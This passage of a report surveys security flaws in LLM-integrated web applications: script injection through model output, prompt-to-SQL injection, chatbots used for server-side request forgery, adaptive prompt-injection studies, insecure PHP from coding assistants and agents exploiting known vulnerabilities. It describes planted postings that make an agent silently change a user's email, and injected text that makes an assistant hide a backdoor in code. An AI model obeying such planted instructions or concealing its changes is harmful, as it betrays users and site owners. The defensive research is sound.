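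Other components can add HTML after the sanitiser has finished or bypass it altogether. MaxKB, an AI assistant for businesses, had a component that processed special tags in the model's replies and bypassed the normal sanitising, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-39426*. In Open WebUI, when a formula made the component that displays maths fail in a particular way, the page inserted the formula's source as HTML, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026). A script in the formula would run for anyone who viewed the message, including people who opened a shared chat.

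A content security policy is a set of rules that the server sends with a page, telling the browser which scripts it may run and which addresses it may load material from. A strict policy can stop an injected script even when encoding and sanitising have failed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72727* describes a script stored in the moderation queue of Discourse, a program for running online forums. The script worked only on sites that had changed or disabled the default policy. Neither the bank's page nor the page that Quarkslab attacked had an effective policy.

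Microsoft warns against treating such a policy as a fix for the underlying flaw. The attacker's HTML stays in the page and may do harm without a script. Quarkslab found that the model could be led to include an image whose address contained a summary of the patient's medical data. Loading the image would send that summary to the attacker's server, so the policy has to restrict images as well as scripts.

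Sites can also mark a session cookie as unreadable to scripts. This prevents a script from stealing the cookie, but the script can still send requests from the victim's browser while the page is open.

Cybernews also recommends strict limits on what users can type. Such limits were not enough in the bank case, where the payment system excluded the dangerous characters but the model put them back. A check on the model's output would have caught them.

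### Whether the flaw is becoming rarer

ITPro reports that cross-site scripting in general is in decline, and Cybernews credits companies' stronger security practices. There seems to be no count that shows whether chatbots follow the same trend. New cases continued to appear through 2026:

- In January, OSV's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026) recorded a critical flaw in ChatterMate, a tool for building chatbots, which ran scripts that visitors entered in the chat.
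- In February, OSV's *CVE-2026-25802* (2026) recorded that New API, a program for managing access to models, could run a script when a model included one in its output.
- In March, OSV's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026) described a flaw in Discourse's AI tool for sorting posts. An attacker could write a post that made the model output a script, which ran when a moderator or administrator viewed the flagged post. Discourse issued a patch, and OSV rates the severity as medium.

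These records can't establish a rise either. More products now display model output, and more researchers test them, so the number of reports could grow even if each product were safer. The records also leave out much of what happens on companies' own websites, where flaws such as those at Lenovo and the bank become public only if someone publishes an account. Rehberger, Cybernews and Positive Security all describe their own tests, and none reports that criminals used the flaws.

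The flaw is easy to reintroduce because companies display the same model output in many places. Escape points out that securing the chat window does not protect the support console or ticket system that later shows the same conversation. It adds that support consoles get less security testing than the pages customers see, even though their users have more privileges.

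## Chatbots connected to databases and internal web addresses

A shop's chatbot can look up a customer's order if developers have connected the model to a database or given it a tool that fetches web addresses. The server then runs the database commands or makes the web requests that the model writes, using access the customer doesn't have. An attacker can misuse that access only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the server accepts what the model writes. Two groups of researchers have tested how readily models comply in applications where little else protected the data.

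### From a question to a database command

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, use the name prompt-to-SQL injection for attacks that make a chatbot run harmful database commands. They studied chatbots built with LangChain, whose basic database chatbot works in three steps:

1. LangChain sends the model the visitor's question and a description of the database's tables, and asks for a query in SQL.
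2. It runs the query that the model returns.
3. It sends the results to the model, which turns them into an answer.

LangChain also offers an agent version, which can run several queries to answer one question.

Parameterised queries don't solve this problem, because the model writes the whole command instead of inserting a visitor's text into one the developer wrote. The command is valid SQL and contains no inserted text for a filter to detect.

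The researchers built a small job site with one table of users and another of job postings. Its chatbot had permission to read, change or delete anything in the database, so only the model's behaviour protected the data. They tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 20 times each.

With LangChain's standard instructions, a visitor could delete a table, change another user's details or list all the users just by asking. The researchers then added rules to the instructions, telling the model never to change data and to show users only their own records. These rules stopped some crude attempts. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, describes one such attempt, in which a user asked for someone else's email address. The model wrote a query for a record belonging to both people at once, which returned nothing. More elaborate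 wording got past both rules in every run.

An attacker could also plant instructions in a job posting and wait for another user to ask about vacancies. One such posting made the chatbot say there were no jobs. It worked every time on the basic chatbot and 60% of the time on the agent. Another posting made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then have used password recovery to take over the account.

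The team repeated the attacks on six other models. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents. The other four, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, were vulnerable to every attack, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 carried out the email attack imperfectly. They changed the address, but mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating the change without answering. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions rather than to the models detecting the attack.

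GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate. The team could not reproduce the email attack on it in the 2023 version of the study but did in the 2025 version, so the earlier failure was poor evidence that GPT-4 was safe.

### Attacks on five existing applications

The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, which they installed on their own machines to avoid harming real users. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. Together they found a working attack on every application and succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of attack, application and model.

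The team then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write attack prompts. They used attacks on their own job site as training data, but the model still produced working attacks for 11 of the 23 combinations, mostly against GPT-3.5. Attackers could therefore automate some of this work, and prompts developed on one application can help against another.

Two of the applications had restrictions that worked regardless of the model's output. Dataherald's code rejected any command that would change the database, which ruled out both the direct attack on data and the email attack. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a second query. The analysts could still make both applications give false answers.

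Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) write in *Words Become SQL* that public reports of attackers destroying customer databases in this way remain rare, and suggest that limited disclosure is one reason. They cite three published vulnerabilities (CVE-2024-36189, CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509) as evidence that frameworks already in use have this weakness.

### What the database defences stop

The team's set of defences, LangShield, has four parts. The first checks the model's query and rejects anything except a command that reads data. The second rewrites the query so that it covers only the rows the user is entitled to see. If the model asks for everyone's email address, the database returns only the user's own. These first two parts are ordinary programs, and each took less than two milliseconds on average. The third puts the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the model has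 less need to query the database, but this becomes expensive when there is a lot of data.

These three parts don't stop a planted posting from making the chatbot give false answers about vacancies, because the query that retrieves the posting is legitimate. The fourth part is a second model that checks the query results for planted instructions before the main model receives them. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results.

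That test used a fixed set of prompts, many of which a model had produced by rewording others. Nobody kept adjusting an attack until the guard missed it, which is how Nasr and colleagues tested other defences. Pedro's team calls the guard a best-effort measure and acknowledges that an attacker may be able to manipulate this second model too.

The 2023 version of the study recommends using a read-only database role instead of checking the SQL. A role is a named set of permissions that the database enforces. The website keeps one connection with full permissions for its ordinary pages and gives the chatbot another that can only read. If the model writes a command to delete a table, the database rejects it.

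A database role is usually harder to get around than a filter that looks for forbidden commands. *Words Become SQL* mentions cases where attackers could bypass the restrictions on database tools that were supposed to be read-only. In some databases, a command that appears to read data can call a function that changes it, and a filter may miss this.

The 2023 paper warns that permissions apply to whole tables, so a chatbot that can read the user table may still reveal every user's details. PostgreSQL, the database in the experiment, can also restrict access by row, but the application must then reliably tell the database which user is asking.

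### The chatbot as a confused deputy

A chatbot that uses its access on an outsider's behalf is called a confused deputy. The system receiving its request recognises the chatbot and grants access without checking who originated the request. In comparing the risks of language models with older web vulnerabilities, Singh and colleagues put prompt injection in the same category as confused-deputy attacks.

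The problem can arise even when the model writes no SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot that took an order number from a customer's message and passed it to a fixed lookup function. The function never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking, and order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses. A parameterised query would not have helped, because the query itself was correct.

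Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application, TicketOracle, to study how a chatbot can act as a confused deputy in server-side request forgery, where an attacker induces a server to send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. TicketOracle's chatbot answers questions about concerts, and its only tool fetches any web address the model supplies. The chatbot's machine also runs an administration service that holds user records and can delete accounts. The service doesn't ask for a login but accepts requests only from programs on that machine, so the chatbot can contact it while an outsider can't do so directly.

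The researchers tested four direct attacks, in which the attacker typed into the chat. In the first, the attacker tried to find out whether a particular service was running on the machine. In the second, the attacker requested user records, and in the third, the attacker deleted a user. In the fourth, a "blind" attack, the attacker made a similar change through an address that returned no information. In a fifth attack, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the chatbot read them when another user asked about the event.

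The researchers supplied the internal address in every attack, so the model didn't have to find a flaw or write an exploit. The experiment tested only whether the model would request that address. They ran ten trials of each attack on each of seven models in April 2026.

| Model | Detect a service | Read user records | Delete a user | Blind change | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
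|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successful trials out of ten, from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian. The first four attacks used the ordinary prompt.*

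In otherwise identical applications, Llama 3.3 complied in all 40 direct trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in none.

The models in between did not reliably refuse the most harmful requests. GPT-oss never disclosed user records but deleted a user every time. Gemini also deleted a user every time, but refused the blind attack, which could do the same damage. A developer who tested only one of these attacks could easily misjudge how a model responds to the others.

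For most attacks, the researchers counted a success only if the model made the request and repeated the result in its reply. A model that deleted a user without reporting it would have counted as a failure in the "delete a user" column. The researchers avoided this problem for the blind attack by checking the server's log.

### A list of permitted addresses in the prompt

The hardened version of TicketOracle gave the model a list of permitted addresses and event names and told it to refuse anything else. This stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models. It was less dependable against the planted review: successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama.

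The list was only text in the prompt, and the program did not check requests against it. According to the planted review, the list now included the internal address, and Llama accepted this. If the program had enforced the list, it would have blocked the request regardless of the review.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment doesn't establish their claim that hardening the prompt amplified the attack on Llama. They added text to the planted review to get around the hardened prompt, so both the prompt and the attack changed. The sample is also small. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the trials were independent, all four failures would fall in the same version about 9% of the time. The experiment does show that the hardened prompt failed to protect Llama.

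### What zero successes in ten trials can show

A model that complies with an attack 20% of the time will refuse ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Zero successes in ten independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). GPT-5.2 and Claude had 40 refusals each, which would lower the limit to about 7% for each model if all four direct attacks had the same success rate. But success rates can differ greatly between attacks, as they did for GPT-oss and Gemini.

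Even the 26% limit is too low, because the ten trials took place in the same conversation. The model could read its earlier replies, which makes another refusal more likely after the first. In the service-detection test, Claude's answers shrank from long explanations to refusals of almost one word as the researchers repeated the request. In the extreme case, where the first answer determines the other nine, ten refusals provide no more information than one, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

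Llama's perfect scores have the same weakness, since complying once may have made the model more likely to comply again. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the weakness matters less for judging whether Llama is safe.

The researchers also did not aim to develop better attacks or find the best one for each model, although simple techniques like those in the prompt-to-SQL study no longer worked on the newer models. TicketOracle is therefore good evidence that current models differ and that some resist simple attacks, but it can't show how GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 would perform against someone who kept changing the wording.

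### Measurements with attackers who adapt

A public competition provides better evidence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would affect 13 leading models without the user noticing. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

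Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled attacker learns from failures and can reuse a prompt that works. An application that blocks users after a few suspicious requests would make repeated attempts harder.

The latest models resist many of the attacks people devised in such competitions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that reused competition attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team therefore built a stronger automated attacker, in which several AI agents work together and adjust their attempts based on the results.

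They tested it in 100 artificial situations where a model was using tools for a user. The attacker had to make the model call an unrelated tool, such as a health tracker while it was booking a tutoring session. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions because a model that would follow other planted instructions may still refuse to delete a user's files, just because it recognises deletion as dangerous. A harmless goal tests whether the model keeps to the user's instructions.

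The attacker could reliably manipulate models that had seemed robust in public tests, and it was more successful when the researchers ran it with a more capable model. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash were particularly easy to manipulate, despite scoring well on ordinary benchmarks.

The experiment doesn't measure the risk for a finished product, because the team switched off Gemini's protections outside the model and an attacker on a real website may not receive such detailed feedback. Its results also can't be compared with the competition's success rate per attempt, because the experiment measured the share of situations in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

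Adaptive attackers have also succeeded against close predecessors of the two models that refused everything in TicketOracle. The competition included Claude Opus 4.5, and Kurakin and colleagues describe an attacking model from 2025 that succeeded against GPT-5. The newer versions may be more resistant, but their TicketOracle scores do not justify giving them unrestricted access to internal systems.

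### Controls enforced outside the model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider controls in the application's own code the most important protection, because they work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. In TicketOracle, the model could supply only the name of an event instead of a web address. The program would check the name against its list of events before constructing the address itself. A successful injection might then fetch the wrong concert but could not reach the administration service.

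The same approach would have protected the customers whose order details leaked. The lookup function should search only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever number the model supplies. Pedro and colleagues likewise advise developers to use prepared queries or fixed functions where possible, and to keep sensitive data in a separate database that the chatbot can't access.

Some assistants need to visit addresses that developers can't list in advance, so the program has to check each address before fetching it. Simply comparing text isn't enough, because the same internal address can be written in several forms and a permitted site can redirect a request to a forbidden one. The program should convert each address to a standard form, reject internal destinations and repeat the check after every redirect.

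If the application's check fails, network rules can still block all outgoing requests except those to approved destinations. This would prevent a chatbot from reaching other internal servers and the cloud service that gave NetSPI's testers temporary credentials. But a request that a machine sends to itself doesn't pass through a firewall between machines. In TicketOracle, administrators would need a rule on the machine itself, or would have to run the chatbot somewhere else.

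The administration service should also require a login instead of trusting every program on its machine. Without credentials, the chatbot could still discover that the service was running, but it could not read records or delete users. TicketOracle also allowed deletion through a GET request, the type that browsers use to open a page, although by convention GET requests should only retrieve information. If the service had followed this convention, the chatbot's tool could not have deleted anyone, because it could send only GET requests.

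A chatbot may also reach internal addresses through components that developers don't think of as web tools. Some programs that read XML, a format for exchanging structured data, automatically load files or addresses mentioned in a document. If a chatbot writes XML for such a program, an attacker might get the chatbot to include an internal address, which the program would then load. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian proposed this attack but did not test it. Developers can prevent it by stopping the program from loading external material.

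Some planted instructions still work when the chatbot has only the current user's permissions. Even if the job site's chatbot could change only the account of the person using it, a malicious posting could make it change the email address of anyone who asked about that job. The website could require users to confirm such changes outside the chat, or give the chatbot no permission to make them.

Limits on outgoing requests are especially valuable for companies with unpatched internal servers, because even a tool as simple as TicketOracle's could deliver a prepared exploit that needs only one request. TicketOracle did not include a vulnerable server, but it showed that several models would send an attacker's request to an internal address. If the application or network blocks that address, the exploit can't reach the server by this route, even if the model complies and the server is unpatched.

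## Coding assistants that write PHP for live websites

Code from a coding assistant can cause harm long after the model writes it, whereas in the applications described so far, a chatbot's output did its damage while the chatbot was running. When a developer asks a model for a login page or an upload form and puts the result on a web server, the code becomes part of the site, and any visitor can send requests to it. If the code has a vulnerability, an attacker can exploit it with familiar methods, without the model having to write an exploit.

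Models often introduce such vulnerabilities by accident when answering ordinary requests. An attacker might also cause one deliberately by planting instructions in material the assistant reads, but there is much more evidence about the accidental ones.

### PHP sites written by GPT-4 in 2024

In *LLMs in Web Development*, Tóth, Bisztray and Erdődi (2024) had GPT-4 write 2,500 small PHP websites. They assembled each prompt at random from 171 tasks (such as a comment section for a blog), 53 types of product and 100 visual styles. The prompts asked for complete, ready-to-deploy code but didn't mention security.

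The team ran the sites in containers and tested them with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that sends test inputs to a site and looks for signs of SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The scanner found SQL injection on 175 sites, reflected cross-site scripting on 202 and stored cross-site scripting on 36. The researchers also searched the source code for upload forms that didn't check the file type. From both methods, they concluded that 26% of the sites had at least one flaw an attacker could exploit.

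Upload forms account for more than half of that figure. Of the 482 sites that accepted uploads, 376 (78%) didn't check the file's extension. If the server runs PHP from the folder where it stores uploads, a visitor can upload a program and run it by opening its address, which can be as serious as a remote code execution flaw in PHP itself. The team could not establish this for every site from the source search, but they audited 50 of the upload sites and confirmed the flaw in all of them.

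About half of the 2,293 sites that used a database lacked prepared statements (also called parameterised queries). The scanner found SQL injection on only 175 sites, partly because many were too simple for an attacker to exploit the omission. The researchers examined 50 sites on which neither method had found a problem and discovered four flaws. Of the other 46 sites, 33 did little more than display fixed content. More realistic sites would probably have been vulnerable more often.

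PHP's own features can also lead to insecure code. Tóth and colleagues recount a test by the security researcher Nathan Nehorai, in which a code-completion tool used PHP's loose equality operator to check a secret token. The operator converts values of different types before comparing them, so a visitor could pass the check without knowing the token. When Nehorai asked for a secure version, the tool still didn't use the strict equality operator.

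The study's percentages are for a model from early 2024. The prompts also asked for a "sample" application in a single file, which may have led GPT-4 to write simplified code like that in a tutorial.

### Newer models still write exploitable servers

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the server side of 28 web applications, each in 14 frameworks, a total of 392 tasks. It checks that each program works, then runs exploits against it. In the original results, the best model produced a program that worked and resisted the exploits in 35% of tasks, and about half of all working programs were exploitable.

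Scores have risen since then. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had reached 56.1% on the leaderboard by 4 October 2026. But 86.2% of its programs worked, so about a third of the working ones were still exploitable.

These scores depend heavily on how many attacks the benchmark tries. BaxBench runs only one to four security tests on each application. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new exploits for the same applications, which flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound. They then used the method to build AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 36%. Letting models work as agents, with tools to run and correct their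 code, helped only slightly on the original applications.

The *Agent Security League*, built by the security company Endor Labs, tests agents on existing software projects instead of new applications. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe* explains that it is based on SusVibes, a 200-task benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In mid-2026, the best security score was 24%, for the code editor Cursor running GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

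| Test and model | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and passed the security tests | Share of working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5, no mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5, general reminder about security | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7% | 36% | 56% |
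| Agent Security League, Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24% | 72% |

*Scores for Claude Opus 4.5 from Farinha, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from von Arx and colleagues (without resource-exhaustion tests), and for Cursor from Endor Labs. The last column follows from the other two.*

The Agent Security League takes its security tests from fixes for real vulnerabilities, so every task involves code that is easy to get wrong. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that agents get three-quarters of ordinary programming tasks wrong. Agents can score too well by remembering or looking up the published fix. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports that this had inflated some results, but that after the company corrected them, agents still produced working code much more often than secure code.

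Recent results for PHP are scarce. BaxBench includes one PHP framework, Lumen, and it was among those where models did worst. The overall scores may therefore overstate how well models write PHP. However, Lumen is much less common than WordPress or Laravel, and results on it are weak evidence about either.

The framework may matter as much as the model for a site's security. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two coding agents build the same web application and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. The agents' scores mostly reflected which framework the application used. A PHP site built on a framework that encodes output automatically is probably safer than one of the Oslo study's single-file sites, even if the same model writes both.

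Developers can also ask for secure code. As the table shows, a general reminder to follow good security practice raised Claude Opus 4.5's BaxBench score by ten percentage points. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.7 a more detailed list of security requirements for 59 short Python tasks. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, which suggests that the model could often prevent a flaw but didn't do so unless told.

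The share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%, partly because the stricter code rejected inputs that the tests expected it to accept. On BaxBench, for example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password of five. The share that passed both kinds of test rose from 20% to 31%, but with so few tasks, this change could be due to chance. Farinha also designed the tool that supplied the requirements, so an independent test would be valuable.

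### How planted text could sabotage the code

A coding assistant may read the project's files, a library's documentation or a web page with an example, as well as the developer's request. Strangers can write some of this material, and an attacker could use it for indirect injection, telling the assistant to leave out a security check or add a backdoor, a hidden way into the system.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the backdoor version in 2025. In a simulated case, a user attached a collection of social media posts and asked an assistant to write a program to analyse them. One post contained planted instructions. The assistant wrote the program in Python but included a function that would fetch a command from the attacker's server and run it. The function's name suggested that it collected additional data.

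The attacker didn't need to know what program the user would request, because the planted text included an instruction to find a natural place for the extra code. Unit 42 says the same approach could work in other programming languages. The user would still have had to run the program, although some assistants can run commands themselves.

Unit 42 showed that an assistant could hide a backdoor in otherwise useful code. It didn't report how often the attack succeeded, and the backdoor would have compromised the user's computer, not a public website. To affect a PHP site, the assistant would have to put the backdoor in the site's code, and the developer would have to deploy it without noticing. Current models resist many planted instructions, although a persistent attacker may still succeed.

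A backdoor that contacts the attacker reveals which server is running it, but the connection may also alert the site's owner. A missing security check creates no connection and looks like an ordinary mistake, but the attacker would have to find out which sites had deployed the faulty code.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* searches published vulnerabilities for evidence that an AI tool wrote the faulty code. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it identified 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated critical or high severity. None of the ten most recent entries were in PHP.

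The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers' growing use of these tools could explain the rise even if the code has not become less secure.

The project's researchers confirmed that AI tools had caused the vulnerability in fewer than 0.2% of the more than 46,000 advisories they scanned. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the confirmed cases a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. He gives the example of OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security advisories. His team could confirm AI tools as the cause in only about 20 of them because most traces of the tools had disappeared. The count also leaves out most flaws in custom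 websites.

These cases are evidence of insecure code, but they don't establish that anyone manipulated the assistant. If an attacker had caused one of the mistakes with planted text, the published vulnerability could look the same.

### Finding the flaw before an attacker does

As with applications that run a chatbot's code, an attacker doesn't need a zero-day in PHP, and installing every update doesn't remove the flaw. If the faulty code exists only on one site, no outside maintainer will publish a patch, and a scanner that compares version numbers with a list of known vulnerabilities won't detect the flaw. Closing the chat, removing the planted text, or switching to a better model doesn't repair code that is already on the server.

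A careful reviewer has a good chance of noticing Unit 42's backdoor, because a program that analyses posts has no reason to run commands from another computer. A missing permission check is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know it should be there, and the people who rely most on coding assistants are the least likely to recognise such flaws. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers requested scripts as a non-expert would and used them without review. Nine of the 17 types of vulnerability appeared in code from all three AI platforms tested.

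Automated scanning can help people who can't review the code themselves. Scanners that attack a running site are good at finding common mistakes, but they missed four flaws in the 50 apparently clean sites that the Oslo researchers checked. They would probably also miss a backdoor that opens only when it receives a secret value. Static analysers read the source code and can find risky patterns that a visitor never sees, but according to von Arx and colleagues, they raise false alarms and miss flaws, and their accuracy depends on the language and framework.

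Language models can also search for backdoors. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit*, where many of the tasks involve finding backdoors in compiled server programs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 65% and ranked third of 26 models. A model might do better on a PHP site, because PHP source code is easier to read than a compiled program. However, a 65% pass rate would be too low to replace other checks.

Provenance checks record who or what wrote each change and, ideally, which outside material the assistant read. They don't show whether the code is safe. They are most useful after someone discovers a planted document, when the owner can look for everything the assistant wrote after reading it. Comparing the files on the server with the reviewed version reveals changes made after the review, but not a flaw that the reviewer approved.

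Some server settings protect a site even if every check fails. If the server is set not to run PHP from the upload folder, a visitor can't use the most common flaw in the Oslo study to run a program there. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown addresses would stop a backdoor like Unit 42's from fetching commands.

### Whether human developers do better

Human developers made all of these mistakes long before they had coding assistants. To judge how much harm the assistants add, researchers would have to compare model-written code with the code people would otherwise have deployed. The Oslo study had no human comparison. The Agent Security League can't provide a fair one because its tasks come from vulnerabilities that someone later had to fix, so it includes only tasks that the original developers got wrong.

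*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that recent studies consistently find more security problems in model-written code than in human-written code. Such results depend on which human code the researchers choose for comparison. Code from a mature project has usually been reviewed and corrected over years, which would put a model's first draft at a disadvantage.

A 2023 experiment with developers by Perry and colleagues, cited by Farinha, avoids part of this problem. Participants who used an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistants available then were much weaker, so the result may not hold for current ones. But overconfidence could still matter, because a developer who trusts the code has less reason to review it.

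What people would have done without the assistant also depends on who they are. A professional might have written the same PHP by hand, with similar flaws. Someone who can't program might have used an established product that others maintain, or had no website. In that case, using the assistant could add a vulnerable server to the internet even if the model writes safer PHP than the average developer.

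## Tests of how well models exploit known web vulnerabilities

Attackers need a working exploit to take advantage of a flaw in a website. Since 2024, researchers have given models copies of vulnerable software in isolated environments to test whether they can produce one. The researchers ask for the exploit openly rather than through prompt injection, sometimes with the provider's safety filters switched off, so the results mainly show what models can do.

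### GPT-4 and 15 published vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent from GPT-4 and 91 lines of code. A "one-day" vulnerability is one that is already known. The agent could use a web browser, a command line, a code interpreter and a search engine. The researchers tested it on 15 vulnerabilities, 14 from the public CVE database and one from an academic paper. About half were in PHP software, including WordPress plugins, and others were in Python packages and container software.

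The agent could read the published description of each flaw and had five attempts at each. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two free vulnerability scanners exploited none. The comparison with the scanners means little, because they can't carry out an attack on their own and didn't work on several of the targets.

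Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%). The researchers concluded that it was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. But it identified the right flaw in five cases without a description and exploited only one of those, so the descriptions seem to have helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. The agent also tended to choose one kind of attack, such as SQL injection, and never try another.

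A public advisory could therefore give an attacker's model much of the information it lacked. GPT-4 posed little threat to sites whose flaws nobody had published, but more to sites whose owners were slow to install patches.

Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% would run from about 60% to 98%. The sample was not random, because the researchers left out closed-source software and flaws they couldn't reproduce.

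The agent could search the web, so it may also have found published exploits, which a novice with a search engine could have found too. The paper doesn't report how often the agent found exploit code this way. Memory of the training data can't explain the result, since GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended.

Other researchers couldn't easily check these results, because Fang's team withheld the prompt from the public version at OpenAI's request and offered it only to people who asked. The team also judged by hand whether each attack had succeeded.

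### Teams of agents without a description

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tried to overcome the single agent's tendency to stick to one attack. A planning agent explored the website, and a manager then chose among six other agents, most of them specialists in one type of attack, and could pass on what earlier attempts had revealed. The researchers tested the system on 14 web vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave the agents no descriptions of the flaws and made sure the agents didn't look them up online.

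The team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts, twice the share that a single GPT-4 agent exploited without descriptions of them. Only 18% of individual attempts succeeded. The same system exploited none of the vulnerabilities when it ran on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, two open models of the time.

*AutoPentest* (2025) questions the "zero-day" label because these 14 vulnerabilities were already public. The researchers had also exploited each one by hand, so every site the agents faced had an exploitable flaw. That is an easier task than searching sites that may have none.

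The agents also received user accounts for attacks that required them. In a test on flusity-CMS, a PHP program for managing websites, an agent logged in with its account, opened the administration pages and stored a script there. An outside attacker would first have had to obtain a login.

### CVE-Bench and its PHP applications

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench*, a larger test, from 40 critical vulnerabilities in free, open-source web applications, all published within six weeks in 2024. About 24 of them affect PHP applications, and 11 of those are in WordPress or its plugins, so CVE-Bench is the most relevant of the major tests to ordinary PHP sites.

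An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. A program checks the result. In the "zero-day" version, the agent receives the site's address, the list of goals and sometimes basic instructions for using the application. In the "one-day" version, it also receives the official description of the flaw.

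When the benchmark launched, three agent designs running on GPT-4o exploited at most 13% of the vulnerabilities when given no description of them and 25% when given one, with five attempts allowed. A year earlier, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of Fang's 15 vulnerabilities, so scores depend heavily on which flaws, agents and scoring methods the researchers choose.

One of the three designs was an improved version of the 2024 team of agents. Many of its successes depended on sqlmap, a free program that automates SQL injection. In a billing system, sqlmap found the flaw, the agents failed 12 times to write their own attack, and then sqlmap extracted the data. An attacker who knew how to use sqlmap could have done the same without a model.

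*CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, apparently with only 34 of the 40 tasks. A later audit found problems with how version 1.0 measured success, which the developers corrected in version 2.0. *CyberEvolver* also gives lower launch scores than the original CVE-Bench paper, at most 10% without a description of the vulnerability and 12.5% with one.

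The 90% may therefore be too high. But the faults in version 1.0 were there at launch, when agents scored far lower, so they probably don't account for most of the rise. A stronger model may also be better at satisfying a faulty test, so the size of the real improvement is hard to determine. GPT-5.3-Codex has several successors, but they have little room to score higher on the original version of CVE-Bench.

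### From a crash to a working exploit

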